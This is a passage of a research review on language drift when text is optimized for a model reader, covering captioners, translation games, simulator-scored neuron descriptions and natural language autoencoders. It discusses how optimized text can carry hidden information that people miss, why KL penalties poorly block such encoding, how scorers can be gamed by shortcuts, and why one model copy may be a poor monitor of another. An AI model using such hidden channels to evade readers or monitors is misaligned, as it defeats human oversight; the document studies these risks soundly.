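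The captions look harmless. One reads "A person holding a water bottle with a dog in it." To check whether such captions only helped the retriever rule out frames from a distant part of the scene, Dessì and colleagues left only the target and its two closest neighbours. The retriever still chose correctly 48.7 per cent of the time, compared with 33.3 per cent for guessing. They don't know how it does this. The captioner and the retriever both use CLIP to process images, so differences between frames that only CLIP registers may affect the captioner's choice of words, and the retriever may be able to recover them. Nobody had trained the captioner to help the retriever, so the result isn't an example of drift, but it shows that two related models can share information through ordinary-looking English before any optimization begins.

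Dessì, Bevilacqua and colleagues (2023), in *Cross-Domain Image Captioning with Discriminative Finetuning*, did train the captioner for a retriever. ClipCap writes a caption *c* for image *i*, and a frozen CLIP retriever compares the caption with that image and 99 random others. If *m*(*c*, *j*) is the match between the caption and image *j*, the reward is

*R* = log [ exp *m*(*c*, *i*) / Σⱼ exp *m*(*c*, *j*) ],

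the log-probability that the retriever gives to the right image. On web images, training raised the retriever's accuracy from 82.5 to 94.4 per cent. People then used the captions to pick a target from ten similar-looking images. They were right 36.2 per cent of the time with the original ClipCap captions and 47.6 per cent with the trained ones. With the alt-text that web authors had written for the images, they scored 42.8 per cent. With about 500 judgements per type of caption, the gain over the original captioner is solid, but the lead over alt-text could be luck.

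The change in wording shows why people benefited. ClipCap had learned its style from alt-text, which is often vague out of context. Its most characteristic adjectives included "young", "biological" and "trendy"; after training they were "red", "green" and "blue". For one picture, the caption was "digital art selected for the #" before training and "a boy in a pond with a lot of stars" after it. Dessì and colleagues noticed no decline in grammar, which they attribute to starting from a fluent model. But the captions weren't always true. One wrongly called a cartoon avatar a bird, though a person still found the right picture because the caption also mentioned a pink nose.

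The studies seem to conflict partly because they compared different things. The 2022 study gave the same text to people and to a model, and found that the model got more out of it. The 2023 study gave people text from before and after training, and found that training helped them. Both findings can be true of the same captions because, in the terms of the selection model, a writer can improve both what people can use and what only the model can use.

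The tasks also differed. Random web images differ in colour and in what they show, so the easiest way to help the retriever was to name visible things, which helps people too. Neighbouring video frames hardly differ in any way that a short, plain caption would mention, and any remaining signal is more likely to be one that people miss. When Dessì and colleagues tried their trained captioner on sets that included such frames, the retriever's accuracy rose from 26.8 to 36.2 per cent. They didn't give those captions to people, so we don't know whether human readers would have done better too. When they used similar-looking images as distractors during training, the captions became less like human ones, and retrieval on other datasets improved in one case and worsened in another. They suspect that the harder task led the captioner to fit quirks of the one retriever, and they suggest alternating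 between several.

More recent captioners use language models as readers. In *CapRL* (2025), a language model that can't see the picture answers questions about it from the caption alone, and its accuracy becomes the captioner's reward. A caption containing "red frisbee", for example, would earn a reward on the question "What color is the frisbee?" A follow-up, *CapRL++* (2026), reports that this training made a captioner with 3 billion parameters about as good as one with 72 billion, measured by how well other models can use the captions. When the reward came instead from a model that judges caption quality, captioning got worse during training. *CapRL++* describes some judges that favour overly short captions and others that reward long passages only loosely tied to the image. Empty text is less likely to earn a reward from a reader that has to answer checkable questions than from one that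 gives an opinion.

*VCap* (2026) used human annotators to check a reward-trained captioner on 500 images. Another model listed possible errors and omissions in captions from five systems, and the annotators confirmed or rejected each one. The trained captioner did best, ahead of much larger commercial models, and its training reward tended to rank captions as the annotators did. This is good evidence that the captions stayed accurate. The check would not reveal whether true sentences also carried hidden information for models, because the annotators only checked claims and never had to use a caption to find anything.

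### Countermeasures

One countermeasure is to freeze the reader, as Lewis and colleagues did in the negotiation experiment. Lazaridou and colleagues retrained four of their writers with a frozen reader that had learned from human captions. People's success rose by one to six points for three of the writers and fell by three points for the fourth.

Visual grounding adds the picture to the reward. Lee and colleagues gave the first translation network three terms to maximize:

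*R* = log *p*(German | English) + β₁ log *p*(English) + β₂ log *p*(image | English).

The first term is the original reward. The second, from a language model, measures how plausible the sentence is as English, and the third, from an image-retrieval model, measures how well the sentence fits the picture. The weights β₁ and β₂ set how much each counts. The fluency term isn't enough alone, because a sentence about democracy is good English even when the message should be about elephants. With a language model trained on general text, the fluency term raised the English score from 12.38 to 21.63, and adding the picture term raised it to 23.65. With a language model trained on image captions, the two terms together reached 26.24, close to the original 27.18. Lee and colleagues found no case like "punk" in the networks trained with both terms.

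The German improved as well, from 24.51 without the extra terms to about 27.9 with them, so bad English had given the agents no advantage over good English. Lee and colleagues think the extra terms helped by narrowing the range of codes that training had to search. For explanations of a model's internal states, the difficulty is finding something that can serve the same purpose as the picture.

Seeded iterated learning needs no pictures. Lu, Singhal and colleagues (2020), in *Countering Language Drift with Seeded Iterated Learning*, took the idea from research on how languages change as each generation learns from the last. They start with a "student" pair of agents that already use English, and repeat four steps:

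1. Copy the student pair to make a "teacher" pair.
2. Train the teachers on the task for a short time, during which their language may drift.
3. Have the teacher writer produce messages for many examples, and train the student writer to imitate them for a limited number of steps.
4. Freeze the student writer and train the student reader to understand it.

The short imitation phase acts as a filter because the student has time to pick up the regular patterns in the teacher's messages but misses many of the oddities. Consistent with this, a language model assigned the student's English a higher probability than the teacher's in most rounds. The protection also weakened, as this explanation predicts, when Lu and colleagues had students in a simpler game copy the teacher's full probabilities for too long.

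In the French-English-German game, ordinary training raised the German score by 11.3 points and lowered the English score by 10.2. Seeded iterated learning raised the German score by 12.6 points and left the English score about where it started. When Lu and colleagues stopped the procedure partway and continued with ordinary training, the English began to collapse at once while the German kept improving, so the procedure had held drift back without removing its cause. It also improved fluency more than meaning, since the English became more probable but its fit with the pictures stayed constant.

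The simplest countermeasure is to keep training on human examples alongside the task, with a weight that sets how much they count. Lewis and colleagues' alternating updates are a version of this. Lu and colleagues found that a low weight gave good German but let the English drift. Higher weights stopped the drift, and the English was up to 1.2 points better than with seeded iterated learning, but the German was 0.9 to 3.6 points worse. Lu, Singhal and colleagues (2020) reported in a follow-up, *Supervised Seeded Iterated Learning for Interactive Language Learning*, that training with human examples mixed in can collapse at a late stage, while seeded iterated learning produces models that assign lower probability to real human text. They combined the two methods to reduce both problems.

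### From small agents to large language models

All these agents had a shallow knowledge of English. Lee and colleagues' translators had learned theirs from a collection of talks, and each had a single layer of 256 units. "Punk" was probably easy to reassign because the network had few other uses for it. A large language model has seen the word in many contexts, and changing its meaning would disturb many predictions, so word swaps like this one should be rarer, though these small experiments can't show how much rarer. They do show that partners that learn together can change what words mean, that the pressure to do so lasts as long as training does, and that a high score doesn't reveal the change.

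Large models can also adopt a new way of communicating without any training, which the small agents could not do. *Investigating the Development of Task-Oriented Communication in Vision-Language Models* (2026) prompts vision-language models, which process both images and text, to develop special-purpose variants of language for a game like those above, and tests how hard the variants are for outsiders to interpret. The study shows what models can do on request, so it provides little evidence about whether they would drift from ordinary language unprompted.

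In *Shaping Shared Languages*, Kouwenhoven, Peeperkorn and colleagues (2025) had people and language models play a similar game with artificial languages, in pairs of two people, two models, or one of each. All three kinds of pair learned to communicate reliably. Human pairs and model pairs developed different vocabularies, and those of the mixed pairs were more like the human ones. Including a person may therefore help keep a code usable by people, though the study used invented vocabularies, so it didn't test whether English words would keep their meanings.

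The closest counterpart in reinforcement learning on large models is the study by Sullivan and Koller, who rewarded language models for correct answers. On tasks that were new to the model, this made the reasoning traces drift more than supervised training did. Identical copies of a model that were trained with only the random seed changed also became less legible to each other, as one would expect if each run develops some conventions of its own. One such copy may therefore be a poor monitor of another.

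Sullivan and Koller also prove that developers can't limit drift in this kind of training without limiting the expected reward. This is compatible with the translation game, where better English came with better German, because a limit on the best possible reward matters only if training would otherwise get close to it. Lee and colleagues' unconstrained agents were far from the best possible German, and the constraints helped them find a better solution. A constraint is therefore more likely to lower the reward in practice when a stronger optimizer searches more thoroughly.

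There is less evidence on large models trained jointly to talk to each other. *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026) argues that the early results should extend to them, and that joint training could also reshape the concepts behind the messages, but it offers no new measurements. *Verifiable Semantics for Agent-to-Agent Communication* (2026) proposes showing such agents the same events, checking whether they apply a term in the same way, and letting them rely only on terms that pass. Repeating the test later can detect drift. The method cut disagreement by 51 per cent in fine-tuned language models and by 72 to 96 per cent in simulations. But agents can agree on a term that people don't understand, as the two translation networks did with "punk", so the test would need to include a human reader, or at least an independent one.

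## Feature descriptions scored by a simulating model

Feature descriptions should drift less than the small agents' messages did, because the writer and the reader are usually both large language models, and most developers only measure the descriptions or select among drafts. The evidence is consistent with this, but most of it is about how much the scores can be trusted, and less is about how people read the highest-scoring descriptions.

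### From active passages to a score

Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, described the neurons of GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters. They used the much larger GPT-4 both to write the descriptions and to score them. The procedure has four steps:

1. Run GPT-2 XL on 50,000 passages and keep the 20 in which the neuron is most active.
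2. Show GPT-4 these passages, with the neuron's activation at each token, and ask for a short description of what the neuron responds to.
3. Give only the description to another copy of GPT-4, the simulator. It predicts the activation at every token of ten passages, on a scale from 0 to 10. Five of the passages excite the neuron strongly and five are random.
4. Compute the correlation between the predicted and the true activations.

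The correlation is Pearson's, as in the study by Oikarinen and colleagues, but over tokens instead of images and with the simulator's prediction *s*ᵢ in place of the human label:

*r* = Σᵢ (*a*ᵢ − μₐ)(*s*ᵢ − μₛ) / √[ Σᵢ (*a*ᵢ − μₐ)² · Σᵢ (*s*ᵢ − μₛ)² ],

where μₐ and μₛ are the means over all the tokens.

Suppose a neuron responds to "stop" after "don't" or "won't", and the only passage is "We won't stop the bus", with each word as one token. Two candidate descriptions might lead the simulator to these predictions:

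| Token | True activation | Prediction from "the word 'stop'" | Prediction from "negations" |
|---|---|---|---|
| We | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| won't | 2 | 0 | 10 |
| stop | 8 | 10 | 0 |
| the | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| bus | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Each column has a mean of 2. For "the word 'stop'", the products of the deviations are 4, 0, 48, 4 and 4, which add up to 60. The squared deviations add up to 48 for the true activations and 80 for the predictions, so *r* = 60/√(48 × 80), or about 0.97. For "negations", the products are 4, 0, −12, 4 and 4, which add up to 0, so the score is 0.

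The first description is incomplete, because the neuron would not activate at "bus stop". This omission barely lowers the description's score, since the passage contains no such case. A private code such as "amber amber 7" would also score 0.97 if the simulator had learned to make the same predictions from it.

Most of the real descriptions scored poorly. Bills and colleagues at OpenAI reported that more than 1,000 of the 307,200 neurons had a description that scored at least 0.8, and that most of those neurons were not very interesting. Asking GPT-4 for possible counterexamples and revising the descriptions in light of them raised the scores. This is mild optimization, and it should also make a description more accurate, because the revisions are based on what the neuron does.

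Bills and colleagues also had a stricter test, which replaces the neuron's activations inside GPT-2 XL with the simulated ones and measures how much the model's output changes. This test takes a lot of compute, and *Automated Interpretability* (Atkinson and Feucht, 2024) reports that Bills and colleagues relied mostly on the correlation after finding it a reasonable substitute.

### Detection and fuzzing

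Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024) reported in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* that a given sparse autoencoder feature activates in less than 0.01 per cent of contexts. They argued that a good description should above all distinguish those contexts from the rest, and that predicting the exact strength of each activation matters less.

Their detection score comes from the task described earlier, in which a model decides from the description whether a passage activates the feature. In fuzzing, marks pick out certain tokens in each passage, and the model decides whether the description fits the marked tokens. A common summary of the answers is balanced accuracy,

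BA = ½ · [ P(yes | feature active) + P(no | feature silent) ],

for which guessing gives 0.5 whatever the mix of passages.

The description "the word 'stop'" shows how detection and fuzzing differ. In detection, the model would wrongly accept "The bus stop was empty". In fuzzing, it would correctly accept "We won't stop" with "stop" marked, and correctly reject a passage where the feature is inactive and "the" is marked. A description that names the right token but leaves out the context can therefore do well in fuzzing and worse in detection, so Paulo and colleagues recommend using more than one score.

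Scoring 100,000 features with a 70-billion-parameter Llama model cost about $590 by detection and $680 by fuzzing, compared with $3,600 to $18,700 by simulation. Paulo and colleagues mention that developers could use such scores as feedback to train the models that write descriptions.

### The best of 25 drafts

In the strongest selection experiment, *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description*, Choi, Huang and colleagues (2024) from the research group Transluce set out to describe 458,752 neurons in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. GPT-4o-mini first wrote 50 descriptions for each of 2,000 neurons, and a simulator picked the best one for each. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini on the selected descriptions. The fine-tuned model then wrote 25 descriptions for each neuron, and the simulator again picked the best.

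This goes beyond selection, because the writer was fine-tuned on the first winners. If the fine-tuned writer produced each wording exactly as often as it appeared among those winners, the two rounds together could make a given wording up to 50 × 25 = 1,250 times more likely. A wording that started with a one-in-a-million chance would still have at most a 1 in 800 chance of winning.

Choi and colleagues also replaced the prompted simulator, which they found too slow, with a copy of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct fine-tuned to predict activations. They trained a first version on random draft descriptions from GPT-4o-mini, and a second on the drafts that the first had ranked highest. Both versions were trained to predict the neuron's true activity, regardless of what the description meant. Suppose, as an invented example, that the model writing the descriptions often uses "technical terms" for neurons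 that respond to brackets. The simulator would learn to predict activity on brackets whenever it read "technical terms", and choosing the highest-scoring descriptions would then favour that phrase for those neurons.

Choi and colleagues acknowledge that "the simulator can learn uninterpretable patterns between the description and neuron activations", and that it may then give higher scores to descriptions that people find less interpretable.

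For comparison, the researchers had a person write descriptions of 100 random neurons. Four experts tried the task first, and the researchers chose the one whose descriptions most consistently scored well. That expert, one of the paper's authors, wrote about three descriptions per neuron and could revise them after seeing the simulator's scores. The researchers then took the best human-written and the best machine-written description of each neuron and scored them on new passages, using both the fine-tuned simulator and a larger Llama model that they had prompted but not fine-tuned.

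| Simulator | Selected descriptions | Expert's descriptions | Neurons where the selected description scored higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned, 8 billion parameters | 0.61 | 0.55 | 75 of 100 |
| Not fine-tuned, 70 billion parameters | 0.38 | 0.34 | 65 of 100 |

The second simulator is a better test for drift because it had not been trained on the writer's descriptions. If the selected descriptions had outscored the expert's only because they used a code that the fine-tuned simulator had learned, their lead should have disappeared with the second simulator. Instead, it was 11 per cent of the expert's score with the first simulator and 12 per cent with the second. But both simulators are Llama models and may interpret text in ways that people don't. The expert had also revised for the fine-tuned simulator, so both sets of descriptions could contain wording that suited it.

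For one neuron, the selected draft was clumsier than the losing ones, but a person can learn more from it. It read "word fragments 'ab', 'stab', 'LAB', 'CAB', 'aty', 'НАБ', 'EB'" and scored 0.86. Four other drafts scored between 0.01 and 0.28, including the fluent but vague "specific terms related to technical information or official documentation".

A direct test of the warning would show people selected and discarded drafts for the same neurons and ask them to predict where each neuron is active. Choi and colleagues did not run such a test, though they suggest training future simulators on predictions that people make from descriptions. None of the human studies discussed next, two of which are more recent, tested descriptions chosen by a fine-tuned simulator, so the question remains open.

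### Agreement between people and model scorers

Bills and colleagues had considered a related danger, that descriptions might predict a neuron's activity in ways people can't interpret. They hired contractors to evaluate descriptions, and Atkinson and Feucht report that people preferred the ones with higher scores.

Paulo and colleagues measured how well model scores agree with human ratings for descriptions of sparse autoencoder features. People rated on a four-point scale how well a description fitted what had activated the feature in a passage. The researchers compared the human and model orderings of 81 features, using a rank correlation that is 1 for identical orderings and about 0 for unrelated ones. The correlation was 0.69 for fuzzing, 0.60 for simulation and 0.59 for detection. It was only 0.32 for a score that uses a small model to measure how similar the description is to each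 passage. That score was also the cheapest, at about $50 for 100,000 features, which gives developers a reason to choose it despite its weaker agreement with people.

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, found a rank correlation of 0.85 between human and model results on a different task, in which a person or a model sees five passages, four of which activate a feature, and has to find the odd one out. The researchers did the human part themselves for 56 features and chose correctly 65 per cent of the time, where guessing would give 20 per cent. The model, Claude Sonnet 3.5, usually did somewhat worse, which they take as a sign that models don't rely on convoluted patterns that people miss. The result shows that people and models mostly agree on which features are coherent, but the task involves no descriptions, so there was no text that could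 drift.

Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran a small user study in *C2R* to validate GPT-5-mini as a scorer for their new kind of sparse autoencoder. Three annotators each studied 30 features, described each one, and predicted which of 15 new passages would activate it. Their predictions matched GPT-5-mini's 97.3 per cent of the time, or about 12 disagreements in each person's 450 predictions. The correlation between human and model scores averaged 0.74 and ranged from 0.63 to 0.86 across annotators. The correlation is probably lower than the match rate suggests because most features scored near the maximum, where a few disagreements can change their ranking.

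The annotators and GPT-5-mini did not read the same descriptions, however, because each annotator wrote their own. The high match rate shows that people and models draw similar conclusions from the same active passages, but not that they would interpret the same description alike.

All three sets of figures also compare scores across features. Human and model scores can both be higher for features that are easier to describe, yet differ on which of 25 descriptions of a single feature is best. Selecting a description depends on agreement about the descriptions of that feature. The preference test by Bills and colleagues comes closer to measuring this agreement, because people were judging between descriptions.

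Even if the score agrees well with people's ratings of drafts, that agreement would weaken among drafts selected for high scores. In the earlier selection model, with *U* and *R* equally variable and uncorrelated, the score has a correlation of 0.71 with usefulness to people across all drafts, but only about 0.45 across the winners from batches of 25. The winners all have high scores, so the remaining differences between their scores are less informative about usefulness. Reinforcement learning could go further and produce wording unlike anything in the sample that people rated. Agreement on ordinary descriptions is therefore a reason to trust the scorer on ordinary descriptions, but much weaker evidence that it can be trusted on optimized ones.

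### Errors behind high scores

In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023), Huang, Geiger and colleagues tested 300 of the descriptions by Bills and colleagues that had scored at least 0.8. GPT-3.5 listed words and phrases that fit each description, and the researchers put these into sentences to see whether the neuron responded. They also searched a large collection of text for places where the neuron was active and checked whether the description covered them.

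Only 64 per cent of the examples that fit a description activated the neuron, and the descriptions covered only 50 per cent of the examples that activated it. One neuron described as "days of the week" responded to "Wednesday" but not to "Thursday", and was also active in a sentence about Philadelphia. Among these 300 descriptions, those with higher scores did not have fewer errors.

A partly false description can score perfectly because it is tested on only ten passages, five that strongly activate the neuron and five chosen at random. Suppose a neuron responds only to "2000", but its description is "the years 2000 and 2001". The five strongly active passages all contain "2000", so they fit the description. The error can show up only if one of the five random passages contains "2001". If one passage in a thousand does, the chance of this is 1 − 0.999⁵, or about 0.5 per cent, so the description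 would almost always score perfectly. Drawing more drafts and selecting the best wouldn't help, because the false claim doesn't affect the score when no test passage contains "2001".

Huang and colleagues then tested whether GPT-2 XL uses the neurons as their descriptions suggest. They gave the model a prompt such as "The year after 2023 is", but set certain neurons to the values they take when the year in the prompt is 2000. If those neurons carry the year, the model should answer "2001". The swap worked about as often with neurons chosen by their descriptions as with randomly chosen ones, except when the descriptions were about numbers. It worked much better with neurons chosen because their measured activity followed the concept. So a description can predict when a neuron is active without helping people control the model.

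Conversely, Paulo and colleagues found a feature that makes the model produce words about reputation, although no simple description covers the passages that activate it. To catch such cases, they strengthen the feature while the model writes and measure how much the resulting text increases the description's plausibility to a scoring model. Features with low fuzzing scores did slightly better on this test than features with high ones. The test is close to the one Šekrst and Geld recommend, since the description has to fit what the feature does.

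In another demanding test, EleutherAI had a simulator, instead of the autoencoder, predict the activations of a whole layer's features from their descriptions, and fed the results back into the model. The simulator identified fewer than half of the active features in arbitrary text, and the model's performance fell dramatically.

Some errors come from vague wording. More than 30 per cent of the descriptions by Bills and colleagues contain the phrase "related to", and one reads "sentence-ending punctuation, specifically periods". Huang and colleagues ask whether that includes question marks. The simulator must choose one interpretation to make its predictions, and the description scores well if that interpretation happens to match the neuron, though a person may choose a different one. Selecting descriptions by score could therefore favour vague phrases even if the simulator's interpretation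 of words stays the same.

Huang and colleagues suggest writing explanations in a restricted form of English with fixed interpretations, or in a programming language. They concede that people would need training to understand the explanations. Either language would also be a code, but a public one that people could learn.

Huang and colleagues did not compare descriptions before and after optimization, so none of these errors is evidence of drift. Their figures can serve as a baseline for writers trained on simulation scores.

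### Random networks and arbitrary settings

One control is to score features that a model never learned. Heap and colleagues applied sparse autoencoders to transformers with random weights, and Korznikov and colleagues tried autoencoders with random feature directions. In *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, Chen (2026) summarizes both studies as finding that these features scored close to trained ones. The descriptions may still have been accurate. Even a random network receives different words as different numbers, so a random feature may respond to a few particular words, which a description could correctly name. But a high score is therefore not evidence that the feature plays a part in anything the model has learned.

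Scores also depend on how the test is set up. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (van der Ben, Roch and colleagues, 2026) varied the collection of text, the random draw of passages, the model that wrote the descriptions and the phrasing of the descriptions. For every score, these choices together accounted for more of the variation than the choice of autoencoder. In simulation scores for the small model Pythia-160M, the random draw alone accounted for 59 per cent of the variance, and the autoencoder for less than 7 per cent.

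The averages stayed fairly stable across random draws, but the rankings of individual features did not. For simulation and detection, the ten best features in one draw overlapped with the ten best in another about as much as chance would predict. Two papers that report different scores may therefore have tested equally good features.

Some of the selected descriptions may have scored highest only because they happened to suit the passages used for scoring. Choi and colleagues tested this by scoring the selected descriptions for 100 neurons on new passages. The average change was only 0.04, so luck with the passages explains little of their result.

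### A rule that ignores the description

Chen asked whether it is possible to get a high score without using the description. The main test case was a set of stored fuzzing results from Neuronpedia, a public site for browsing features. In passages that activate a feature, the software marks only tokens with at least 30 per cent of the passage's peak activation. In passages that don't activate the feature, it marks a fixed number of tokens at random. It calculates that number from the average count of all active tokens, including weak ones, so these passages have more marks on average (3.6) than the activating passages (1.9).

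Chen wrote a rule that answers "no" if a passage has exactly this fixed number of marks and "yes" otherwise. The rule uses neither the description nor the passage's words. The table compares its balanced accuracy with that of language models given both. For the last row, Chen rebuilt the GPT-2 tests so that active and silent passages had the same pattern of marks.

| Fuzzing test | Rule that counts marks | Language models |
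|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, 500 features | 0.969 | 0.838 |
| Gemma-2-2B, 12 features | 0.981 | 0.794 |
| GPT-2 small, with matched marks | 0.499 | 0.860 |

The rule has an unfair advantage in the first two rows because Chen gives it the fixed number. A version that uses only the marks in each test scored 0.902 on another 500 GPT-2 features, still higher than the language models' 0.844. On the Gemma tests, the comparison between this version and the language models was inconclusive.

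A related weakness of simulation scores is that they don't distinguish between predicting which passages activate a neuron and predicting which words do. For 400 neurons from the data of Bills and colleagues, the predictions of GPT-4's simulator had an average correlation of 0.160 with the true activations. Chen calculated that a predictor given only each passage's average activation would score 0.288. Some of that credit is legitimate, since a description that names the topic of the most active passages should earn it.

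The existence of a shortcut does not show that the language models used it. Neither of the two models in the GPT-2 tests was less likely to accept an active passage when the passage had the number of marks typical of a silent one. Matching the marks lowered the accuracy of one model, Llama-3.1-70B, by only 0.001. Chen also stresses that the results do not show that published rankings of features or autoencoders are wrong. A preregistered test found no evidence that a similar cue, the position of the most active token, had changed the ranking of the features. But the test was not very sensitive. When Chen planted a cue, the test missed it in all 200 trials.

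A shortcut like this raises the scores of all 25 drafts equally, so it gives a writer no reason to change its wording. The problem grows if developers fine-tune the scorer, because it may learn the shortcut and depend less on the description. Differences between good and bad descriptions would then affect the scores less, and selection would depend more on noise. Chen trained a small scorer on Neuronpedia's passages without any descriptions, and it reached 83 per cent of the score of the same model trained with descriptions.

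To test whether a scorer uses descriptions when no such cue is available, Chen cut passages from ordinary web text so that the active tokens could fall anywhere. The scorer was Jev, a commercial model that chooses among fixed answers. Its average correlation over 49 features was 0.331 with the correct descriptions and 0.013 when the descriptions were shuffled among the features. The correct descriptions also helped an openly available Llama model with 8 billion parameters, which averaged 0.194 with them and 0.019 with shuffled ones.

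But a private code would also pass this control, because shuffling would give features the wrong descriptions whether they were in code or in English. Rewording the descriptions better tests whether the scores depend on ordinary meaning. When van der Ben and colleagues paraphrased their descriptions, lasting differences between features accounted for 86 to 93 per cent of the variance in simulation scores and 82 to 93 per cent in detection scores, so the exact wording mattered little. For fuzzing, the share was only 24 to 27 per cent. They conclude that fuzzing responds to surface wording, but its scores were unstable under almost every change they made, so noise may partly explain the result. Paraphrasing the winning and discarded drafts of Choi and colleagues would show whether selection had made the winners more dependent on their exact wording.

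## Explanations trained so that a model can rebuild an activation

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues at Anthropic, the company that develops Claude, published the natural language autoencoder method in May 2026. An autoencoder is a network that learns to reproduce its input after passing it through a more compact code, which in this method is a few short paragraphs of English. Choi and colleagues used their simulator mainly to choose among finished drafts, whereas here the model reader's score is used to update the writer at every training step, and the reader is trained at the same time. The two small translation networks were also learning together when "punk" came to mean "child".

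### The verbalizer and the reconstructor

The method needs three copies of a language model. One is the target, which stays frozen and supplies the activations. The other two are the verbalizer, which writes the explanation, and the reconstructor, which reads it. Suppose the target has just read a passage on Korean history that breaks off at "in the Annals of the Jos". The researchers record its activation *h* at the last token, about two-thirds of the way through the layers, and rescale it to length 1. Then:

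1. The verbalizer receives a fixed prompt that asks for four or five snippets of text describing a vector. One token in the prompt is a placeholder. The researchers replace the numbers that would normally represent that token with a scaled copy of *h*, and the verbalizer writes an explanation *z* of up to about 500 tokens.
2. The reconstructor, which the researchers have cut off after the layer that *h* came from, reads *z* but never sees *h* or the passage. A learned formula turns its own activation at the last token into a guess, *ĥ*.
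3. The squared distance ‖*h* − *ĥ*‖² is the error for this explanation.

The reconstruction loss *L* is the average of this error over many activations and explanations. To make it easier to interpret, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report the fraction of variance explained,

FVE = 1 − *L* / E‖*h* − *h̄*‖²,

where *h̄* is the mean activation and E stands for the average over activations. If always guessing the mean gave an error of 0.8 and the reconstructor's error was 0.2, the FVE would be 0.75.

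The two models need different kinds of training. The reconstructor has a text as input and a correct answer, *h*, as its target, so ordinary regression can adjust its weights at each step to bring *ĥ* closer to *h*. The verbalizer affects the error only through its choice of words, which can't be adjusted by small amounts as numbers can, so it is trained by reinforcement learning. It writes several explanations of the same activation, and each one gets a reward based on the reconstructor's error. Both updates use the same batch of explanations.

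Fraser-Taliente and colleagues point out that the loss does not require *z* to be readable, or even to be related in meaning to *h*. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) proves more generally that no reconstruction score can determine what the words mean. Joint training can also shift their meanings. If the verbalizer starts to use a word oddly, the reconstructor learns that usage from the same batch, and its later scores favour that usage.

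### What keeps the text in English

The first safeguard is a warm start. An untrained verbalizer writes nonsense because it has not been trained on activations in place of words. The researchers therefore asked Claude Opus 4.5 to read passages cut off at random points and list the four or five features that a language model would most likely use to predict what comes next. For the Korean passage, Claude wrote that the name of the dynasty needed completing and that a formal historical style would continue. The researchers then trained the verbalizer to produce such summaries from activations and the reconstructor to produce activations from the summaries.

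Claude saw only the passages, not the activations, so its summaries were guesses about what a model might be thinking. The prompt deliberately encouraged such guesses, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that this introduces unknown biases. The style of the summaries, short paragraphs with topic headings, lasted through all the later training. So when a verbalizer writes that the model "expects" something, it is using wording it learned before training for reconstruction began.

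In early experiments without the warm start, some runs degenerated into garbled text while the FVE rose. This is direct evidence that reinforcement learning can improve a model reader's score with text that people can't follow. But the researchers give no figures, and verbalizers without a warm start probably never wrote good explanations. The runs therefore show that the loss permits garbled text, but not that it would cause a verbalizer that already writes fluently to produce it.

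The second safeguard is a KL penalty, which Fraser-Taliente and colleagues subtract from the verbalizer's reward:

β · KL(verbalizer now ‖ verbalizer after the warm start),

where β sets the strength of the penalty. An example shows what it discourages. Suppose the warm-started verbalizer would use a strange word once in a thousand times at some point in the text, and training raises this to half the time. If the other words keep their relative frequencies, the divergence at that point is about 2.8 nats. Now suppose the original verbalizer was equally likely to write "big" or "large", and the trained one chooses between them according to some property of the activation. Each choice costs only log 2, or 0.69 nats, and tells the reconstructor the answer to one yes-or-no question. The penalty is therefore a better defence against garbled text than against hidden information. A false sentence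 in the style of Claude's summaries may cost almost nothing.

Details of the reward also affect the writing. The researchers had used the logarithm of the error to reduce the influence of rare, very large errors, but rescaling the activations later removed that problem. In informal experiments, dropping the logarithm slowed training and slightly lowered some test scores, but substantially improved the writing at the same FVE.

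### Better scores and worse writing

The warm start alone gave an FVE of about 0.3 to 0.4. Reinforcement learning raised it to between 0.6 and 0.8 for Claude Haiku 3.5, Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.6. The FVE rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of training steps, so each doubling of the steps added about the same amount.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used five tests with known answers to check whether the text also became more informative. In one, the target model has read about 30 multiple-choice questions in which a black square always marks the right option or always marks a wrong one, and the explanations should reveal which. Scores on all five tests improved during training, though some gains were small. On a test of classifying passages, the score of the verbalizer for Opus 4.6 rose from 83 to 86 per cent. A separate grader answers the questions from the explanations, so the improvement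 can't come only from a code that only the reconstructor can decode. However, the tests don't show that anyone needs the explanations, since a model with the original passage would probably do well on all five.

Meanwhile, the quality of the writing declined steadily. The researchers were not surprised, because nothing in the reward favours good writing. The KL penalty at most slowed the decline. An explanation from a later replication on the small model Qwen3-8B illustrates the style: "Final token 'the awareness of' 'promote the awareness of'". People can follow most text like this, but it takes effort.

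The explanations also contained many false claims. When Opus 4.6 read the first line of a rhyming couplet about a carrot, one explanation quoted the words "Wearing my white jacket, painting in the summer", which are not in the prompt. Claims about a passage's general theme were true more often than claims about details. Claims that recurred in the explanations of several neighbouring tokens were also more likely to be true, so the researchers look for recurring themes and give less weight to single claims.

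The rate of false claims stayed roughly flat from the warm start through training, so by this measurement they are not drift. The researchers had some reason to expect the rate to fall, because deleting a single true claim from an explanation hurt the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, though the difference was noisy. False claims related to the passage also mattered more to the reconstruction than unrelated ones. If a passage is about a dynasty, naming the wrong king still points to the right dynasty, so the false name can help the reconstructor. Šekrst and Geld wrote about this gap between identifying a state and describing it.

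In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) repeated the training on three open models (Qwen2.5-7B, Gemma-3-12B and Apertus-v1.5-8B) and found a less favourable trend. The share of claims that the passage contradicted or did not support rose with the FVE. Late in training, the average explanation had also gained between 0.71 and 1.00 writing defects, such as unclear wording or repetition. Both teams found that the writing got worse, but they disagree about false claims. Their target models, warm-start summaries and judges all differed, so the cause of the disagreement is unclear.

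### The search for hidden information

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested whether the explanations carried information beyond their plain meaning by rewriting them in several ways and measuring how much the FVE fell.

| Change to the explanation | Effect on FVE |
|---|---|
| Paraphrase | Small drop |
| Shuffle the order of the points | Small drop |
| Translate into French | Small drop |
| Rewrite for coherence, removing contradictory claims | Substantial drop |
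| Summarize in two or three sentences | Substantial drop |

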